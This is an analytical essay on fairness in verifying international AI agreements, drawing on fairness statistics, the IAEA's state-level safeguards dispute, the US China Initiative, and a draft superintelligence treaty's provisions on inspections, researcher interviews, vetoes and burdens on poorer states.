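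Neither result makes the unequal errors in the original example unavoidable, because both countries have a base rate of 5%. A regulator could satisfy all three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues by assigning every company a 5% probability of being a violator, though this would be useless for choosing whom to inspect. If it instead used refusals to calculate accurate probabilities separately for each country, it would assign violators an average of 6% in the guarded country and 24% in the open one. This imbalance arises because refusals distinguish violators from compliant companies much better in the open country, so better evidence could reduce it.

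If base rates really differ, better evidence can reduce the errors, but the conflict between the conditions will remain unless prediction is perfect. An official who claims that one country's companies cheat more often needs better evidence than a longer list of recorded violations, which may only show that inspectors looked harder there.

The mathematics does not determine which condition to give up. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and her analysis concerns ratings that lead to harsher penalties. Equal precision seems a reasonable priority when a regulator is deciding whom to question, since a question does little harm and the answer may clear the party. Before imposing sanctions, the regulator should give more weight to how often compliant members of each group would be sanctioned.

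### The dispute over the IAEA's state-level approach

Nuclear inspectors have argued for more than a decade about how far to judge countries individually. The IAEA used to set its inspection goals by applying the same criteria to all states without nuclear weapons that had safeguards agreements, which give inspectors access. Countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, took up much of the agency's effort even when nobody suspected them.

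Under the state-level approach, the IAEA considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole and plans its inspections accordingly. In 2014 it told its governing board that it would take six factors into account:

- the type of safeguards agreement the state has and the conclusions the agency has drawn about it
- the state's nuclear facilities and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of the state's own system for tracking nuclear material
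- the agency's ability to use particular inspection methods there
- the nature and extent of the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience of inspecting the state

A state's capabilities affect how quickly it could build a weapon, so they are clearly relevant. Cooperation is harder to judge fairly, because a state that uses its legal right to dispute the terms of each visit by inspectors might seem uncooperative even if it has hidden nothing.

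Russia attacked the approach at meetings of the IAEA's board in 2012. Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, pieced together its objections from conversations with officials and diplomats, because the Russian government would not discuss them with him. Russia and a few other states worried that the factors would lead to subjective judgements. Russia also worried about the agency's use of intelligence, and it wanted the board, not the agency's staff, to approve the approach. Russia and other states also asked whether the agency was trying to use the approach to gain the wider access that states could grant voluntarily through an additional protocol to their safeguards agreements.

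Russia also complained of double standards. The IAEA had treated Iran severely for failing to report nuclear activities, but had not found South Korea in non-compliance for secretly enriching uranium with a laser. Hibbs reports that some Western experts agreed in principle, but many also thought South Korea's offence was minor compared with Iran's systematic deception. That difference could justify unequal treatment, but an agency that makes such distinctions needs to explain them.

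Most of the people Hibbs asked thought Russia's real concerns were political. They mentioned its poor relations with the United States and a fear that the agency's findings could be used to justify American military action. Russia's motives do not settle whether the factors are fair, and other governments also had questions. Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that governments asked which states the approach would cover and whether the agency could manage and check all the information it needed. Some were unsure whether "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and the "state-level concept" meant the same thing. VCDNP's *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021) later traced the terminology and the tension on the board.

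The agency's staff maintained that the approach was within their existing authority. In reports to the board in 2013 and 2014, the agency said that the approach would give inspectors no new rights and states no new obligations, and that the agency would rely on objective factors instead of political considerations. The board took note of the 2014 report, and the agency has since developed state-level approaches for more than 130 countries.

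Russia still does not accept that this settled the matter. In 2025 the Russian Mission to the UN said it was waiting for a comprehensive report that set out the procedure and each side's rights and obligations. In 2026 it said the approaches were "merely an experiment" until the board had considered such a report and made a decision. There are also practical difficulties, whatever Russia's position. *IAEA Safeguards*, a joint paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov and other Russian and American experts, found that the state-level concept had made it harder for the agency to reach conclusions about states.

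An AI agreement could avoid part of this dispute by listing the factors in its text and specifying who may change them. Disagreements about how to apply the factors to particular states would remain.

### The China Initiative

Researchers have far less power than states to contest a suspicion. In November 2018, the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. Prosecutors also used it against academics they accused of hiding Chinese funding or appointments.

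The US Department of Justice never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so totals vary by source. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases. Of the 148 people charged in those cases, 130, or 88%, had Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, but this does not mean the rest were innocent, because many were awaiting trial or living abroad.

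Several cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury could not agree on a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT professor, after learning that the grant rules had not required him to disclose the Chinese ties at issue. But juries convicted a Chinese intelligence officer of trying to steal aviation secrets, and the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese heritage, of lying about his Chinese ties.

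The 88% figure does not prove prejudice by itself, because an investigation of Chinese espionage will focus on people the Chinese government tries to recruit, and some of them will have family or professional links to China. Comparing people who did the same thing is more informative. If two professors hid the same kind of Chinese appointment and investigators pursued only the one with Chinese ancestry, the appointment would not explain the difference in treatment.

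Comparing the outcomes of prosecutions can also help reveal unequal treatment. The legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim studied people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, before the China Initiative began. He found that about one in five defendants with Chinese names were never proven guilty of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the share among defendants with Western names. This could mean prosecutors charged people with Chinese names on weaker evidence, although the sample was small and names are an imperfect guide to ancestry.

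Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022 after a review. He said that the Chinese government posed a real threat and that he had found no sign of bias in prosecutors' decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting conduct linked to China, or viewed people with ties to the country differently. The department replaced the initiative with a strategy that also covered states such as Russia and Iran.

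Many of the people affected had not been charged with anything. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Scientists who felt unsafe may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

### Interviewing and tracking AI researchers

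The draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues suggests that the United States and China interview people who have worked on restricted topics or work in neighbouring fields, monitor their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher also considers monitoring software on researchers' work devices and sting operations to catch people willing to join a covert project. Governments trying to verify limits on AI research would need cooperation from many of the same kinds of people.

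Scher defines high-risk researchers as those who are relatively likely to carry out important restricted research, for example because they have the expertise or do similar lawful work. This definition does not include ancestry, and it could apply to an engineer at OpenAI as easily as to one at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Officials could still interview some groups of researchers more than others. Suppose there are 30,000 researchers, half of them of Chinese heritage, and 15 people in each half work on covert projects. Interviews raise suspicions about 80% of these 30 people and 5% of everyone else. If officials interview everyone, they will suspect 24 guilty researchers and about 1,500 innocent ones. If they interview every researcher of Chinese heritage but only a third of the others, about 750 of the innocent suspects will have Chinese heritage and 250 will not. They would also find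 12 guilty researchers of Chinese heritage and only 4 others, so the results would seem to justify the choice.

Interviews could affect some people more than others, even if the numbers of interviews were equal. A researcher who left China for Canada and has relatives in China may fear an interview with Chinese officials. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country supervise the interview, but this would help less if the threat were to relatives elsewhere.

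Monitoring can also come with benefits for the people being monitored. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a ban might more readily tolerate questions about their employment from an organisation that helped pay their salaries.

### Two states with a veto

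The draft agreement would also give states unequal power over inspections. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each could block an inspection of its own sites or an ally's, while any other suspected state would have no vote. The agreement would therefore be more likely to miss violations by these two leading AI powers than by other states, unless the two countries' intelligence services or the continuous monitoring of declared sites exposed them.

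The United States and China would also have influence over permitted work. Any training run of more than 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Brazilian hospital training a medical model above that threshold could therefore need both countries' permission, unless the Technical Body had approved an exception. Other members could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their recommendations and adopt its own amendments.

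Scher and colleagues say this structure reflects geopolitical reality, since no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, and that a small Council can act quickly. They expect the Council to expand through negotiation. They compare it to the IAEA's governing board, but that board has 35 members and no single state can veto its decisions. An AI agreement could let the two countries keep their veto over the limits on training but not over decisions to inspect them.

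States outside the agreement would fare worse. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could sell them other advanced chips only with authorisation. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member states, where monitors could see how the chips were used, but Scher and colleagues say that members could restrict this too.

The draft denies chips to non-members because nobody could check how they used them, and because access to chips gives states a reason to join. It does not presume that non-members are cheating, but a peaceful state would still lose access, even if it stayed out for reasons unrelated to AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but disagreement about its status could prevent it from joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, much as it does for nuclear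 material.

Members could face different inspections too. Data centres that had trained frontier models might need closer monitoring because they could contribute most to forbidden training. Military and intelligence sites might admit foreign inspectors less freely and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues argue that varying inspections in this way would be practical and make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but they acknowledge that it could make the agreement less viable if the agreement is "viewed as unfair".

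That risk is serious because powerful states have more secret sites and would receive more of the exceptions. A fair standard would require equal confidence that each site complies, even if the methods of checking differ. If automated checks at an American intelligence centre were less reliable than a visit to a commercial site in Kenya, the American chips should face tighter limits until the checks improved.

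### Small firms and poorer states

A fixed administrative burden is much heavier for a small organisation. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, a week's training on 16 of them, just enough to require approval, costs about $7,000, while a run near the 10²⁴ limit costs about $700,000. If preparing documents and hosting inspectors costs $20,000 in either case, it would nearly quadruple the cost of the small run but add only 3% to the large one's. The small laboratory might abandon the project or fail to report it, and neither choice would show that it was trying to build superintelligence.

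Poorer states could also struggle to meet their obligations. Under the draft, the Council's members would pay for the coalition's regular budget, but every coalition member would have to create or empower an agency to oversee AI research, submit a register of its larger chip clusters, and update that register at least every 90 days. A ministry with two specialists might be unable to update the register and answer an accusation in the same week.

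Suppose that, among states with tiny AI ministries, 60% of violators and 40% of compliant states would miss a reply deadline. A missed deadline would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If, among states with large ministries, 60% of violators but only 2% of compliant states missed it, the ratio would be 30. Treating every late reply as equally suspicious would ignore this difference.

An overseer could give poorer states more time to reply, along with translation and technical help, while asking them to keep any suspicious chips switched off until they do. The IAEA already simplifies reporting for states with very little nuclear material and helps countries improve their systems for tracking it. If a state stays silent after receiving this help, its silence is stronger evidence of concealment. The overseer should not exempt poorer states altogether, because a foreign company might choose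 to hide a data centre in a country that could not supervise it.

### Safeguards against discrimination

Published criteria would let parties see what counts against them and challenge factors with no clear connection to covert development. A regulator could publish the signals it uses, the lawful reasons it accepts for refusing inspection and the evidence it needs before imposing sanctions. It could withhold details that would help violators avoid detection, such as the size of the smallest data centre its satellites can recognise. Ancestry should not be one of the signals. Nationality should matter only where it indicates something specific, such as a law that prevents companies from admitting inspectors, and companies should be able to show that this does not apply to them.

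A party also needs notice of the suspicion and the facts behind it. The notice needs to be specific enough for a government to answer, such as "Import records show 10,000 chips that are missing from your register" rather than "We have concerns about your intentions." If revealing the evidence would endanger an informant, an independent reviewer with security clearance could examine it and give the accused party a summary.

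The accused must be able to reply early enough to affect the decision. Gang Chen faced charges for a year before prosecutors dropped the case over a question about grant rules that officials could have answered before arresting him. If delay could let a dangerous training run finish, an overseer could order the chips switched off first and hear the reply immediately afterwards.

Auditors should then check who comes under suspicion and what investigators find. For each country or other relevant group, they could count the questions, inspections and sanctions, the confirmed violations, and the parties later cleared. In the two-country example, investigators who acted on every refusal would confirm violations in 7% of cases in the guarded country and 30% in the open one. Auditors could see from this gap that a refusal was much weaker evidence in the guarded country.

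Auditors would have to wait for enough inspections, because a small sample can mislead. Twenty inspections in the guarded country would have about a one in four chance of finding no violations, even though 7% of the companies that refused were violators. The auditors would also need the results of random inspections to learn whom the overseer missed. They could give analysts files with the names removed and see whether the assessments changed. Some files would reveal the country anyway, but an analyst who judged the same chip records differently after learning the owner's nationality would have to explain why.
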